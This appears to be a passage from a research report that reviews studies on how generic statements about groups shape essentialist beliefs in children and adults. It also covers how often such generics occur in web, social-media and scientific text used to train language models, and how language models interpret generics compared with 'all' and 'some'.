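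The account also predicts that generics will affect essentialism about social groups more than essentialism about animals or tools. Children essentialize tigers without help from language, because tigers look and behave so much alike. They don't essentialize hammers, and generics about hammers shouldn't change that, since nothing else about a hammer suggests a hidden nature. Social categories vary a great deal in how natural they seem to a child, so language can have more influence on whether children essentialize them.

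If the generic form itself is the clue, the content should matter less than one would think. "Girls are great at math" should encourage a child to think of girls as a distinct kind of person, just as "girls like pink" does. Even a generic sentence that attributes a trait to circumstances should have this effect.

Benitez and colleagues tested this in 2022 with striped hair. Some children were told that Zarpies are born with striped hair, and others that Zarpies are taught to paint the stripes on. Each explanation had a generic wording ("Zarpies") and a specific one ("this Zarpie"). Children who heard the generic wording later saw the category as more coherent, more innate and less flexible than children who heard the specific wording, even when they were told that the stripes were painted on.

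Another experiment that Rhodes and colleagues describe comes closer to removing the generic's content. Children listened to two speakers argue. In one version, the first speaker said that Zarpies have striped hair and the second replied, "No they don't!" In the other, the second speaker agreed about the stripes but objected to the generalization, saying, "No, this Zarpie has striped hair." Children who hear the first argument don't learn what Zarpies are like, but they hear both speakers talk about Zarpies as a kind. Children developed more essentialist beliefs after the first argument than after the second. This is hard to explain by saying that the generic taught them that nearly all Zarpies have striped hair, since the second speaker denied it.

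Outside the laboratory, Benitez and colleagues (2024) studied how parents talk to young children about gender. Children endorsed gender essentialism more when a larger share of their parents' references to gender were generic. This held after the researchers controlled for how stereotypical the parents' remarks were, and also when they counted only generics that went against the stereotype, such as "girls play football". The total number of times parents mentioned boys or girls made no difference, and remarks about a particular girl who plays football were associated with less essentialism. Similarly, Britton and colleagues (2024) found that American parents who used more generics about race had children with more racial bias, even though most of these generics were about structural racism, as in "Black people face discrimination".

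These studies of parents are much weaker evidence of cause than the experiments are. The research on Zarpies showed that parents with essentialist beliefs use more generics, and Rhodes and colleagues report that parents who attribute racial disparities to something intrinsic use more generics when talking about race. Such parents may also pass on their beliefs in many other ways, including which toys they buy and what they praise. Taking account of the content of their remarks removes only part of this problem. A mother's belief that girls are a separate kind of person might lead her to say "girls play football" when she notices, with some surprise, that they do.

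### Kinds without essences

The psychologists Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil argue that a generic only has to convey that a category is a kind, meaning that its members share a reliable pattern of causes and that one can learn about some members from others. On their view, listeners then work out for themselves whether those causes are natural or social. Tax lawyers, for example, are a kind in this sense. Knowing that somebody is a tax lawyer tells you a good deal about her education, her working day and perhaps her income, and these facts are connected for a reason, but hardly anyone thinks that nature made her a tax lawyer.

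Noyes and Keil (2019), in *Generics designate kinds but not always essences*, tested this in four studies with 739 adults. In the first study, they compared generic and specific sentences about invented people called Vawns, and measured separately whether participants saw Vawns as a kind and whether they believed Vawns had an essence. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the generics had a large effect on belief in a kind and a small effect on belief in an essence. In the second study, Noyes and Keil varied the content of the generics and found that they increased essentialism only when they described biological properties. In the third study, generics about neutral properties led people to see animals, tools and human groups as kinds without making them more essentialist about any of them.

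In the fourth study, Noyes and Keil found that people produced more generics about a category once they believed it was a kind, whether they thought nature or society had created it. This matters for interpreting the parents who doubled their generics, because a parent's generics may indicate that she takes the group to be a kind without showing whether she thinks its traits are inborn. A child who treated them as evidence of an essence would be inferring too much.

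Children could still make that mistake, since they have less experience of how society shapes people. Noyes and Keil (2020) tested this in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, a preregistered study of 240 American children aged four to nine. Each child heard sixteen generics about "Vawnsies", who dressed alike but differed in race and gender. Half of the children heard about biological properties, such as feeling sick after drinking milk, and the other half heard about cultural ones, such as believing that fish talk to God.

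To find out whether children saw Vawnsies as a kind, the researchers asked questions like "Is that because he's a Vawnsie?" Children agreed 87 percent of the time, far more often than they did about a property that they had heard of in only one individual. To measure essentialism, the researchers told them about a baby with a Vawnsie mother who grew up with an American woman, and asked whether the child would have the Vawnsie properties. These are the percentages of answers that said yes:

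| Age | Biological generics | Cultural generics |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 65 | 27 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 23 |

Children aged four and five answered the same way about both sorts of property. They said that the baby would inherit a property only 38 percent of the time, which is less than chance, so if anything they leaned towards upbringing. If essentialism were the starting point, they should have said that the baby would inherit both sorts.

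This is good evidence that children don't automatically take a kind to have an essence, but weaker evidence that generics have no effect on essentialism, because every child in the study heard generics. We don't know how the same children would have answered the question about the baby after hearing sixteen specific sentences instead. If the figure for cultural properties had then been 10 percent rather than 27, generics would have raised essentialism. Benitez and colleagues compared the two wordings, holding the explanation constant, and found that generics did raise it. The two results are compatible, because children can take account of what a generic describes and still be somewhat more essentialist than if they hadn't heard it.

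Noyes and Keil also warn against applying their result to every group. Earlier work found that preschool children treat even behavioural differences between boys and girls, such as liking to sew, as inborn. Gender may be a special case, perhaps because children see obvious physical differences or hear many generics about boys and girls. The result may therefore not apply to this report's example of girls and pink.

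### Would "most Zarpies" do the same?

The philosopher Jennifer Saul raised a different objection in 2017. "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" differs from "this Zarpie sleeps in a tall tree" in its grammar, but it also implies that the habit is common. An experiment that compares only these two sentences can't show which difference matters. Perhaps "most Zarpies" or "many Zarpies" would be just as bad. Saul also points out that a sentence about one person can do harm without generalizing. When somebody mentions a violent man's ethnicity for no evident reason, listeners will look for a connection between his ethnicity and his violence.

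Hoicka, Saul and colleagues (2021) tested this with children and adults in *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but Not Essentializing*. They compared generics with statements that imply a high proportion, using words like "most", with specific statements, and with pictures showing how common a property was. Neither the generics nor the high-proportion statements made people more essentialist. Hearing that Zarpies sleep in tall trees, or that most of them do, led people to expect a new Zarpie to do so, but it didn't make them think that a Zarpie child would keep the habit if she grew up somewhere else.

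The result for adults is more informative than the result for children. Generics made adults generalize more than specific statements did, so the wording clearly affected them, but their essentialism didn't rise. For children, Hoicka and colleagues found no difference in either generalizing or essentialism. Since the wording barely changed what children expected of the next Zarpie, it isn't very surprising that it didn't change their views about the nature of Zarpies.

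A more recent experiment with the same kind of comparison had the opposite result. In *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs*, Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues (2025) had people read generic, quantified or specific statements about invented groups and then rate the groups on ten aspects of essentialism. Those who read generics essentialized the groups more broadly than the others did, and in particular were more inclined to see them as natural kinds that one can generalize about. This answers Saul's objection more directly than the original Zarpie experiments could, because generics had a stronger effect than both quantified and specific statements.

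The conflict with Hoicka and colleagues remains, perhaps partly because ratings on ten scales can pick up beliefs that a question about an adopted child would miss. Even if grammar makes a difference in a controlled comparison, using "most" might not help much in practice, because people often remember it as a generic. Rhodes and colleagues add that parents seldom use quantifiers about whole categories when talking to small children, so most of what a child learns about groups from general statements will come from generics.

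### How much depends on the measure

Rhodes and colleagues divide essentialism into a belief in natural kinds and a belief in an underlying cause, and they use this division to reply to their critics in general. They object to drawing negative conclusions about generics from only one of these beliefs, and cite the 2019 studies by Noyes and Keil as an example. They suggest that generics may affect the belief in natural kinds more consistently than the belief in an underlying cause.

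Neufeld and colleagues also think that a lot depends on definitions. They note that some theorists would call part of Noyes and Keil's "kind" measure a measure of essentialism, and would say that the "essence" measure is really about natural kinds. Sorting some of the statements that people rated by both schemes shows how large the mismatch is:

| Statement about Vawns, in brief | Noyes and Keil's measure | Closest strand in Rhodes and colleagues |
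|---|---|---|
| They are all much the same underneath | Kind | Natural kind |
| Something inside them causes how they look and act | Essence | Underlying cause |
| People invented the category (disagreement counts) | Essence | Natural kind |
| No Vawn can ever stop being one | Essence | Natural kind |

Noyes and Keil's essence measure combines several beliefs, so a weak effect on it does not clearly show how generics affect belief in inner causes. That helps Rhodes and colleagues, but it also creates a difficulty for them. Their account predicts that generics make people see a category as objective and fixed, and two of the statements in the measure are about that. If generics mainly increased belief in natural kinds, agreement with those two statements should have raised the overall score more than slightly.

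The reply works less well against Hoicka and colleagues. Their question about a child raised elsewhere concerns only one strand, inheritance, so the answer leaves open whether generics make a group's boundaries seem stricter. But inheritance was also part of the original evidence, because Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek counted choosing the birth mother as a sign that generics had made people essentialist. Hoicka and colleagues asked much the same question and found no effect, so distinguishing between strands doesn't resolve the disagreement.

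Neufeld and colleagues accept that generics can lead to essentialism, but they doubt that the generic form alone is responsible. They ask researchers to separate its effect from those of content and context. They also mention a 2023 finding by Bailey and Knobe that reading that an invented category had a biological essence did not make people more likely to agree with generics about it. By contrast, the parents in the 2012 study produced more generics after the researchers had made them more essentialist, but producing generics spontaneously and agreeing with them on a questionnaire are different tasks.

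The evidence so far is fairly strong that generics lead people to treat a group as a kind whose members are alike in important ways, but mixed on whether generics also make people think the group's traits are inborn. Rhodes and colleagues say most research on how generics lead to essentialism has involved American children from majority-race families with middle or high incomes.

### When circumstances explain the trait

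Girls may play with dolls because of something in girls, or because toy shops put the dolls in the girls' section. The second explanation is structural because it locates the cause in girls' position in society. It can support the generic "girls play with dolls" just as well as the first, since the pattern is stable as long as the shops keep doing this. Similarly, an activist who says "women have trouble getting tenure in math" is probably criticizing universities. Several philosophers have argued that such generics are useful because they present a pattern as something that needs explaining rather than as a series of coincidences.

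Vasilyeva and colleagues asked whether children can understand generics this way. They taught 223 children aged three to eight about two groups, the Zarpies and the Lollies. Zarpies talk loudly, look up as they walk and sleep in tall trees. Lollies talk quietly, look down and sleep in caves. One set of children heard plain generics, another heard specific sentences about individuals, and the rest heard the generics with an explanation. The explanation was that Zarpies live in a land of giants and look up to spot them, while Lollies live in a land of elves and look down to avoid stepping on them.

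When asked why Zarpies paint stripes in their hair, which the story hadn't covered, children who knew about the giants were less likely than those who had heard plain generics to answer in terms of what Zarpies are like or what they prefer. Their odds of giving such an answer were about a quarter as high at ages three to five, and about a fourteenth as high at ages six to eight. Many said instead that the stripes help the giants to see the Zarpies. Children who knew about the giants and elves were also less likely to think that an adopted baby would take after its birth mother. They still expected Zarpies to be like one another, as much as children who had heard plain generics did. So they had learned a generalization about Zarpies without taking it to be a fact about Zarpie nature.

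Another comparison in the study is stronger evidence against the standard account. Plain generics made children generalize more than specific sentences did, but they had no detectable effect on how children explained the new habit or what they expected of the adopted baby, the two measures that concern an inner cause. Vasilyeva and colleagues say that they don't question whether generics *can* promote essentialism, only how generally they do so. The study's design may also help explain the null result. Every child met two groups with opposite habits, and a child who is told that this Zarpie shouts and this Lollie whispers might well conclude, without any generics, that the two are different kinds of people.

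A child who hears about discrimination may still essentialize its victims. Benitez and colleagues found that generics raised essentialism even when they came with a social explanation, whereas Vasilyeva and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a generic lowered it. These results are compatible, and may seem to disagree only because the studies made different comparisons. Benitez and colleagues kept the explanation and changed a specific sentence into a generic, while Vasilyeva and colleagues kept the generic and added the explanation. Vasilyeva and colleagues didn't test specific sentences with the explanation, so their study can't show which combination reduces essentialism most.

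Giants are also an unusually easy cause to grasp. Rhodes and colleagues argue that children find it much harder to use explanations that involve norms or policies, or that contradict something they already believe. Hinton, Ritchie and Vasil found a related difficulty in a study of 110 children aged four to seven and 159 adults. A generic can state a pattern that holds everywhere or, like the sentence about women and tenure, only in a particular setting. Adults used contextual cues to tell which the speaker meant, but the younger children struggled to do so.

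Adults also tend not to use structural explanations without prompting. Neufeld and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Vasilyeva and Lombrozo told adults about an invented immigrant group. Minimal cues were enough to make people interpret generics about the group structurally, but without the cues they more often attributed the traits to the immigrants themselves. An earlier study had found the same preference for internal explanations in five- and six-year-olds, and a weaker one in adults.

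Adding a structural explanation to a generic may not reduce essentialism about real groups. In their second experiment, Shapira and colleagues gave people generics about either invented groups or real ones, such as Mexican immigrants, and sometimes added a structural explanation. The explanation reduced essentialism about invented groups but slightly increased it about real ones. One possible reason is that people already have their own explanation of why a real group is the way it is, so a second explanation mainly confirms for them that the trait exists. This result limits the usefulness of structural explanations as a remedy, because real groups are the ones for which a remedy is needed.

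### A learner that has only text

These theories make different predictions about a language model trained further on many sentences about an invented group, all of them generics. If the generic form itself is the signal, as Rhodes and colleagues think it is for children, even generics that contradict each other should lead the model to treat the group as a fixed, natural kind. On Noyes and Keil's view, the model's explanation of the group's traits should depend on the content of the generics. A model trained on generics about milk making Vawnsies sick would attribute their traits to biology, while one trained on generics about fish and God would attribute them to upbringing. If Saul is right that the effect comes from implied frequency, replacing every "Vawnsies" with "most Vawnsies" should change very little.

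None of this has to carry over to models. Rhodes and colleagues argue that children already expect some social categories to mark deep differences, and that generics help them learn which ones do. A model has no such expectation before training. It could learn one from human writing, which contains many essentialist claims, but it would then be learning essentialism from what writers explicitly say as well as from their grammar.

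Children also consider why a speaker chose those words and how much the speaker knows. Training a base model involves no conversation in which a speaker chooses words for a listener, and it works the same way whether or not the writer knew anything about the subject. But information about what sort of person is writing helps predict the next word, so a model may learn to distinguish confident experts from bigots without treating either as someone talking to it.

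A model could reach the same beliefs as a child in a simpler way. If people with essentialist views write more generics, then generics about a group will tend to occur near claims that its traits are inborn, and a model can learn that association from the statistics alone. The association is less useful if people without essentialist views also write generics. Noyes and Keil's fourth study suggests that people also use generics for groups they think society created. If so, a model would learn from generics mostly that a group is a kind, and much less about why it is one.

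Children in these experiments also start with far less information about the group than a language model has about a real one. A child knows about the Zarpies only from a short picture book, while a model's training data includes descriptions of women in novels, obituaries, medical papers and arguments about whether women like pink. Shapira and colleagues found a contrast between invented and real groups, which suggests that prior beliefs can change or even reverse the effect of an explanation. Teaching a model about the invented Vawnsies would avoid the influence of prior beliefs, but for that reason the results might reveal little about how generics affect the model's stereotypes about women.

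## How often does the text that models learn from describe groups in generics?

If generics in training data teach models stereotypes, the data must contain a fair number of generics about social groups. Philosophers and psychologists often call generics ubiquitous in language in general, which may not hold for the particular mix of shop pages, forum arguments and chemistry papers that models learn from. Generics are also hard to count, because a sentence with the grammatical form of a generic can describe a single event.

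### Building a detector

For *MGEN*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) searched 50.5 million documents from Zyda, an open collection of web pages and academic papers for training language models. They looked only for bare plurals at the start of a sentence, since these are the easiest generics to find automatically. Their software picked out sentences with a plural noun among the first four words, and a parser then checked that a plural noun was the subject of a present-tense verb. This produced 14.3 million candidates.

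Many of the candidates weren't generics. "Tickets cost £12" is about one event, and a news item that opened with "State police report" was about one incident. The researchers trained a small language model called RoBERTa on about 4,900 examples to score how generic each candidate looked, and kept those that scored 0.8 or more. This left about 3.2 million generics, or 22 percent of the candidates. The rejected 78 percent included garbled text and sentences with a section title stuck to the front, as well as reports of single events.

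Researchers usually grade such a classifier with two numbers. Precision is the share of the sentences it flags that really are generic, and recall is the share of the real generics that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The MGen classifier scored above 0.97 on a test set of 3,622 sentences. A program that labeled every sentence generic would still have scored 0.88, because 2,873 of them were generalizations. GPT-4 wrote the non-generic test sentences, and real web text may be messier.

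In a more informative check, two people labelled 300 sentences from the finished collection. They called 87 percent generic, 5 percent particular and the rest unclear, and agreed with each other 82 percent of the time. So the collection is fairly clean, but this check can't measure how many generics the software missed.

The software must have missed many generics. It ignored generics like "a girl wears pink" and any that appeared in the middle of a sentence. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) points out that in longer texts most references to people are pronouns. A writer who starts with "girls are sweet" may spend a whole paragraph describing what "they" are like, and the software would have collected only the first sentence.

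### Generics in web text

Even with these restrictions, the search found about one generic for every sixteen documents. The same software also collected sentences with eleven quantifiers, and generics outnumbered all of them together by more than three to one. These are the counts for generics and the five most frequent quantifiers:

| Wording | Sentences in MGen |
|---|---|
| No quantifier (generic) | 3,183,293 |
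| Some | 225,171 |
| Many | 188,419 |
| Most | 173,021 |
| Often | 107,926 |
| All | 82,752 |

Generics were thus about eighteen times as common as sentences with "most". The exact ratio depends on where the software looked for quantifiers, but a more careful search would probably not close a gap this large.

Excluding function words such as "the", the most common word in the generics was "people", which occurred about 201,000 times. "Women" occurred about 68,000 times, "children" 61,000 and "men" 41,000. In a sample of the full documents, "people" wasn't among the fifty most common words. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues conclude that generalizing about people is one of the main uses of generics. The comparison probably exaggerates how much generics focus on people, because the most common words in the full documents include "figure", "model" and "results", which suggests that long academic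 papers dominate that sample.

A word count also can't show what a sentence generalizes about. "Cucumbers are good for women" contains "women" but is a generic about cucumbers. At most about 2 percent of the generics in MGen contain the word "women", and an unknown fraction of those attribute a trait to women. MGen therefore shows that web text contains many generics about people, but not what share are about social groups.

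In *GeniL*, Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) took pairs of a group and a trait, such as "Irish" and "hard-drinking", from an existing list of associations and searched mC4, a multilingual collection of web text, for sentences containing both words. They gathered more than 50,000 sentences in nine languages, with at most fifteen for any pair. Three annotators judged whether each sentence generalized about a group and, if so, whether it promoted the generalization or only mentioned it. For example, a travel writer who calls Nepalese people the friendliest in the world is promoting a generalization, while a journalist who reports that people resent the Chinese for being "clannish" is only mentioning one.

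Only 5.9 percent of the sentences generalized about a group. Most of the others were like "my French friends think I am rude", where "French" and "rude" appear together without any claim that the French are rude. The share of sentences that generalized ranged from 1.9 percent in Hindi to 8.7 percent in Bengali. In English it was 7.7 percent, and nearly four fifths of those sentences promoted the generalization. In Arabic and Malay, slightly more sentences mentioned a generalization than promoted one.

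These figures cover only sentences in mC4 that contain a listed group and a listed trait, so they aren't rates for the whole corpus. They would also include statements such as "all Swedes are stylish", which this report doesn't call generics. Counting how often a group and a trait occur together, a popular way to measure stereotyping in a corpus, would overestimate explicit generalizations by a factor of ten or more. The error would also differ between groups, so dividing every count by the same number wouldn't correct it.

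Davani and colleagues then trained classifiers to do the annotators' job. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarizes how precise a classifier remains as it finds more of the real cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, random guessing would score about 6, because about 6 percent of the sentences generalize. The overall score in the abstract is 58.7, while the best score in the detailed results is 57.9. Either is far better than guessing but well short of reliable. If a classifier at this level had 60 percent precision and 60 percent recall, it would flag about 5,900 of 100,000 such sentences, which matches the number that actually generalize. But about 2,360 of the flagged sentences would be wrong, and the classifier would miss the same number of real generalizations.

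Performance also varied a lot by language. The best score was about 76 for French but only 18 for Bengali, where the annotators had also agreed with each other much less. Classifiers trained only on English did far worse in most other languages. A count of generalizations in a multilingual training set would therefore be less reliable for some languages, and for the stereotypes that people express mostly in those languages.

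### A million tweets

Social media is where one would most expect sweeping remarks about groups. Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024), in *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, collected English tweets from 2022 that contained words for political, gender or ethnic groups, such as "liberals", "trans" or "Asian people". After removing tweets about more than one kind of group, they had 1,071,265. They had predicted that most would contain a generic about people, but their classifier found one in only 22.4 percent:

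| Group that the tweet is about | Tweets | Share with a generic |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic | 211,344 | 29.8% |
| Political | 684,526 | 21.2% |
| Gender | 175,395 | 18.2% |

The classifier had an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 score of 0.72. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because if 22 percent of tweets contain generics, a program that labeled every tweet as having none would be right 78 percent of the time. Peters and Ojea Quintana acknowledge that some of the tweets the classifier flagged contained no generics.

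Their coding rules probably affect the 22 percent figure more than the classifier's mistakes do. They used a broad definition of generics because they wanted to catch ungrammatical generalizations on Twitter. It covered "Ks usually do F", which this report counts as a quantified statement, and even headlines such as "Democrats expand lead in US Senate", which describes a single event. The rules excluded "i hate white people so much" because it expresses a feeling without attributing a trait. A stricter definition would probably give a lower figure, and the difference might be largest for political groups, since parties are in the news every day.

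The choice of tweets also affects the rate. The search excluded replies. Beukeboom argues that people generalize more freely among those who agree with them and become more specific when someone objects, so replies may well contain fewer generics than original posts. The search terms also included singular words like "politician", which bring in many remarks about individual people.

A separate program rated 74 percent of the tweets with generics as negative, compared with 62 percent of those without. For generics about political groups, the figure was 80.5 percent. Tweets with generics also got more likes and retweets, but the effects were tiny. If a model learned about political parties mainly from posts like these, it would be hard to tell whether the generics or the negativity had influenced it.

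### Generics in scientific papers

Close to a million of the sentences in MGen come from academic papers. Such papers are a modest part of most people's reading, but they are authoritative, and researchers have examined the generics in them by hand rather than with a classifier.

*How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) summarizes an analysis of 1,149 articles from leading psychology journals. One of the generics found was "Whites and Blacks disagree about how well Whites understand racial experiences". Most of the articles had at least one generic about their results, although only 16 percent of the sentences in the abstracts were generic. If an abstract has ten sentences and each has a 16 percent chance of being generic, about 83 percent of abstracts will contain at least one. In the "highlights", the short lists of findings that some journals print, 40 percent of the sentences were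 generic, perhaps because highlights leave so little room for qualifications.

Authors may also benefit from using generics. In three experiments with 1,578 people, DeJesus and colleagues found that readers judged a result more important when the summary was generic than when it included "some people" or "under certain circumstances".

Medical journals vary widely in how often their articles use generics. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, reviewed 533 studies from four leading journals and found generic claims about the results in 46.2 percent of them, but the share was 12 percent in *JAMA* and 77 percent in *The Lancet*. Careless coding is unlikely to explain the gap, because coders from outside the project applied the same rules to a quarter of the material and agreed closely with the researchers. The American Medical Association,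 which publishes *JAMA*, tells authors to limit their conclusions to the population they sampled. If that instruction accounts for much of the gap, the use of generics depends partly on house style, and the amount in a training set depends on which publishers let developers use their articles.

Peters and colleagues found no sign that articles with generics had larger samples, or samples from more countries, than other articles. So a model that treated scientific generics as better supported than other claims would be wrong.

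These figures also use a broad definition of generics. Both reviews counted sentences such as "the study suggests that people with this condition benefit from therapy", which this report classes as hedged. They also counted claims about treatments and abstract phenomena, such as "mindfulness reduces anxiety". Scientific generics about people often describe groups such as "patients with heart failure" or "infants", and relatively few resemble "girls like pink".

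None of these studies measured what share of a pretraining set consists of generics about social groups. MGen comes closest because it drew on text that developers use for training, but it didn't separate social groups from other subjects, such as cells and cucumbers. The other figures don't give this share either, because they have different denominators. The 22.4 percent is a share of tweets that mention a group, the 7.7 percent is a share of English sentences that pair a group with a trait, and the 46.2 percent is a share of whole articles.

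### What people don't write down

A perfect count would still cover only what people chose to write. Writers tend to record what is remarkable and leave out what readers take for granted, which is called reporting bias. Suppose a town has 900 female nurses and 100 male ones, and the local newspaper's reporters write about each of them once. They use the phrase "male nurse" for half of the men, but "female nurse" for only one woman in fifty. Somebody who counted these phrases would find 50 male nurses and 18 female ones, and would conclude that about three quarters of the town's nurses are men. Counting pronouns and first names would correct this mistake, but it wouldn't help with a trait that writers mention only when it surprises them.

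Generics have a reporting bias of their own. People write "mosquitoes carry malaria" and hardly ever "mosquitoes don't carry malaria", even though very few mosquitoes carry it. People also have little reason to write "girls like pizza", because boys like it too. Written generics about groups therefore tend to describe how the groups differ and omit the much larger number of ways in which they are alike.

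Descriptions of individuals can be biased in the same way. Beukeboom reviews experiments in which people used more abstract words for behaviour that fitted a stereotype and more concrete words for behaviour that didn't. For example, a woman in tears might be described as "emotional" and a man in tears as "crying". The first word attributes a lasting trait to her, while the second reports a single action. People also wrote longer sentences about the unexpected behaviour and added explanations for it. So even a corpus that described equal numbers of crying men and crying women could associate emotionality with women. Counting generics would not detect this bias, because these descriptions are about individuals.

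Reporting bias matters more for a learner that has only text. A child who hears that girls like pink also sees girls in green jumpers every day. A model trained only on text learns what girls wear from what people write, and people seldom mention a green jumper unless something about it is odd. Photographs could supply some of the missing evidence to models that also learn from images, although people choose what to photograph too.

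### Frequency and influence

How often a kind of sentence occurs doesn't determine how much it affects a model. Developers filter some sources and repeat others, so the proportions in a raw collection can differ from those in the text the model trains on. The effect of generics also depends on the other text in the training set. A training set may contain tens of thousands of generics about women, but it also contains millions of sentences about particular women, which may outweigh the generics or reinforce them.

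A model could overgeneralize more about a small religious community even if the corpus contains far fewer generics about it. If outsiders wrote most of the text about the community, much of that text may describe what "they" believe and refuse to eat, with very few accounts of what named members did. Beukeboom notes that people see less variety among outsiders than within their own group, and probably describe less of it too. To predict which groups a model will overgeneralize about, it may be more useful to measure generics as a share of the text about each group than as a share of the whole corpus. Researchers could estimate this share by having people label random passages about each group in context.

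## Do language models read generics as claims about every member?

How far generics lead a model to overgeneralize depends partly on how the model reads them. A model that took "girls like pink" to mean only that many girls do could learn from a great many such sentences without exaggerating, but if it took the sentence to mean that all girls do, a few might be enough to make it overgeneralize. Researchers have tested which interpretation is closer to how models read generics, but mostly with sentences about animals and objects. Some researchers excluded sentences about people because of concerns about social bias.

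### Filling in the quantifier

In an early study, Ralethe and Buys (2022) tested which quantifiers masked language models preferred in front of a generic such as "ducks lay eggs". These models are an older type that learns to fill in missing words. Ralethe and Buys concluded that the models showed the generic overgeneralization effect, as people do when they accept "all ducks lay eggs". But Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, point out that Ralethe and Buys counted "some" as evidence of the effect. "Some ducks lay eggs" is true, so a model that chooses "some" hasn't overgeneralized.

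In their own study, Allaway and colleagues counted only "all" and "every". They also had to rule out missing information as the cause, since a model with no information about penguins could treat "all birds fly" as true without overgeneralizing from a generic. They therefore had language models generate examples and filtered out the false and irrelevant ones, which left about 370,000 examples for about 17,000 generics. Some were exceptions, such as "penguins cannot fly", and others were instances, such as "a hummingbird is able to fly". Many exceptions described a circumstance, such as having clipped wings, rather than a species.

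The main test used 10,488 generics about animals and four models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2. The researchers gave each model a generic with a blank in front of it and asked for the five best quantifiers to fill the blank. They counted an answer as overgeneralization if "all" or "every" was among the five. When they repeated the test with an exception in the prompt, GPT-4 gave universal quantifiers much less often and GPT-3 also gave them less often, but GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 gave them more often. A reminder does help people, who accept "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time, but only about 20 percent of the time if they have just judged that male ducks don't.

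The test probably exaggerates overgeneralization, because English has few common quantifiers and anyone asked to list five will soon include "all". How the answers change after an exception is more informative, but this partly reflects vocabulary. GPT-4 often filled the blank with phrases like "only female" or "only fertile", which fit the exceptions well, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 produced far fewer such phrases.

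A second test was closer to the experiments with people. For 1,000 of the generics, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 whether the "all" version was true and, in a separate prompt, whether an exception was true. The two GPT models rejected the "all" version and accepted the exception about 71 percent of the time. In about 2 percent of cases they accepted the "all" version and rejected the exception, which could be because they didn't know the exception existed. The reported figures imply that in roughly a quarter of cases they accepted both, the contradiction that defines the effect. Llama-2 often rejected both statements or gave no clear answer, so its low rate of overgeneralization is weak evidence that it avoids the effect.

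The models' rate of a quarter is lower than the half that people reach with ducks, but the comparison isn't fair to people. Half of all ducks are male, whereas many of the models' sentences had only rare exceptions, which may make them easier or harder to judge.

### What follows for one member

If "sheep have horns" meant that all sheep have horns, then anything that is a sheep would have to have horns. Allaway and colleagues told three models that sheep have horns and that "a Yeb" is a sheep, and asked whether it logically follows that a Yeb has horns. In another version, the prompt also mentioned an exception, such as sheep whose horns somebody had removed for safety. These are the percentages of answers that said the conclusion follows:

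| Model | No exception | With an exception |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89 | 12 |
| GPT-3 | 94 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 99 | 73 |

The conclusion doesn't logically follow in either version, because a generic allows exceptions and the Yeb could be one. The researchers therefore take the high figures in the version without an exception as a sign that the models treat the generic as a universal statement. The models might instead have interpreted "logically follows" as "is reasonable to expect", although they mostly answered control questions that used "all" and "some" correctly.

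The second column is harder to interpret. Nothing in the prompt suggests that anyone has removed the Yeb's horns, so a person who treats the generic as a rule of thumb should still expect it to have them. GPT-4 mostly did. The two older models behaved as if one exception disproved the rule, which is true of "all sheep have horns" but not of "sheep have horns". Or they may have assumed, as people often do in conversation, that hornless sheep were mentioned because they were relevant to the Yeb. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's 2025 test of 28 models, described earlier, shows that models commonly confuse what follows strictly with what follows by default.

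*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) tests whether models give up a generic they have accepted. People who believe that birds fly keep believing it when they hear about penguins. After a model accepted a generic, the researchers added an example and asked again whether the generic was true. They tested seven open models, ranging from 7 billion to a few tens of billions of parameters, on one set of ordinary generics and one set of abstract generics such as "birds have property P".

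All seven models became significantly less likely to accept the generics after seeing an exception, and four of them then never accepted an abstract generic. Leidinger and colleagues describe this as similar to human reasoning, but they also say that people keep the generic in this situation. One would expect a reader to drop the generic if they had taken it to mean "all".

The control conditions make even that conclusion doubtful. Agreement also fell after a supporting example, such as "owls fly", and after an irrelevant one about using hoes to cut grass. After irrelevant examples, four models accepted fewer than half of the ordinary generics they had accepted before. They may have treated the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong, although agreement also fell when the researchers left the earlier exchange out of the prompt. The model OpenHermes showed the clearest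 case of a universal reading. It continued to accept some abstract generics after every supporting or irrelevant example and stopped accepting them only after an exception.

### Stronger than "some", weaker than "all"

A yes-or-no answer can't show whether a model's responses to generics and "all" statements differ by degree. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) measured this in *Bears, all bears, and some bears* by repeating a 2002 experiment with language models. In the original experiment, Gelman, Star and Flukes taught four-year-olds and adults a new fact about a kind of animal, using "all bears", "some bears" or just "bears". Both age groups were most willing to apply the fact to a particular bear after "all", less willing after the generic and least willing after "some".

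The researchers first checked whether ten models that accept pictures as well as text understood "all" and "some". For example, they described a table with twenty blocks, all of them red, and asked whether all the blocks were red. Many of the models said no at least half the time. This matters for other studies that use yes-or-no questions, because a model could reject "all birds fly" out of a general tendency to answer no to questions with "all", without considering exceptions such as penguins.

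Only two models, both from the Qwen3-VL family, passed this test and another on recognizing objects. The researchers gave them invented facts, such as "bears are daxable", about 50 kinds of living thing and 50 kinds of object. They then asked whether one particular bear was daxable and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Both models ranked the three forms as people do, with the generic in between. Both were less likely to apply a generic to an object than to an animal.

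The models' internal states showed a similar pattern. As a model reads, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states, which represent the text so far. In the middle layers of the larger model, the hidden states for "all bears" were close to those for "every bear". The same was true of "some bears" and "certain bears", and of "bears are daxable" and "a bear is daxable". Since "bears" and "a bear" differ in form, the grouping seems to reflect meaning. The researchers only observed this pattern, so they can't tell whether it affects the models' answers.

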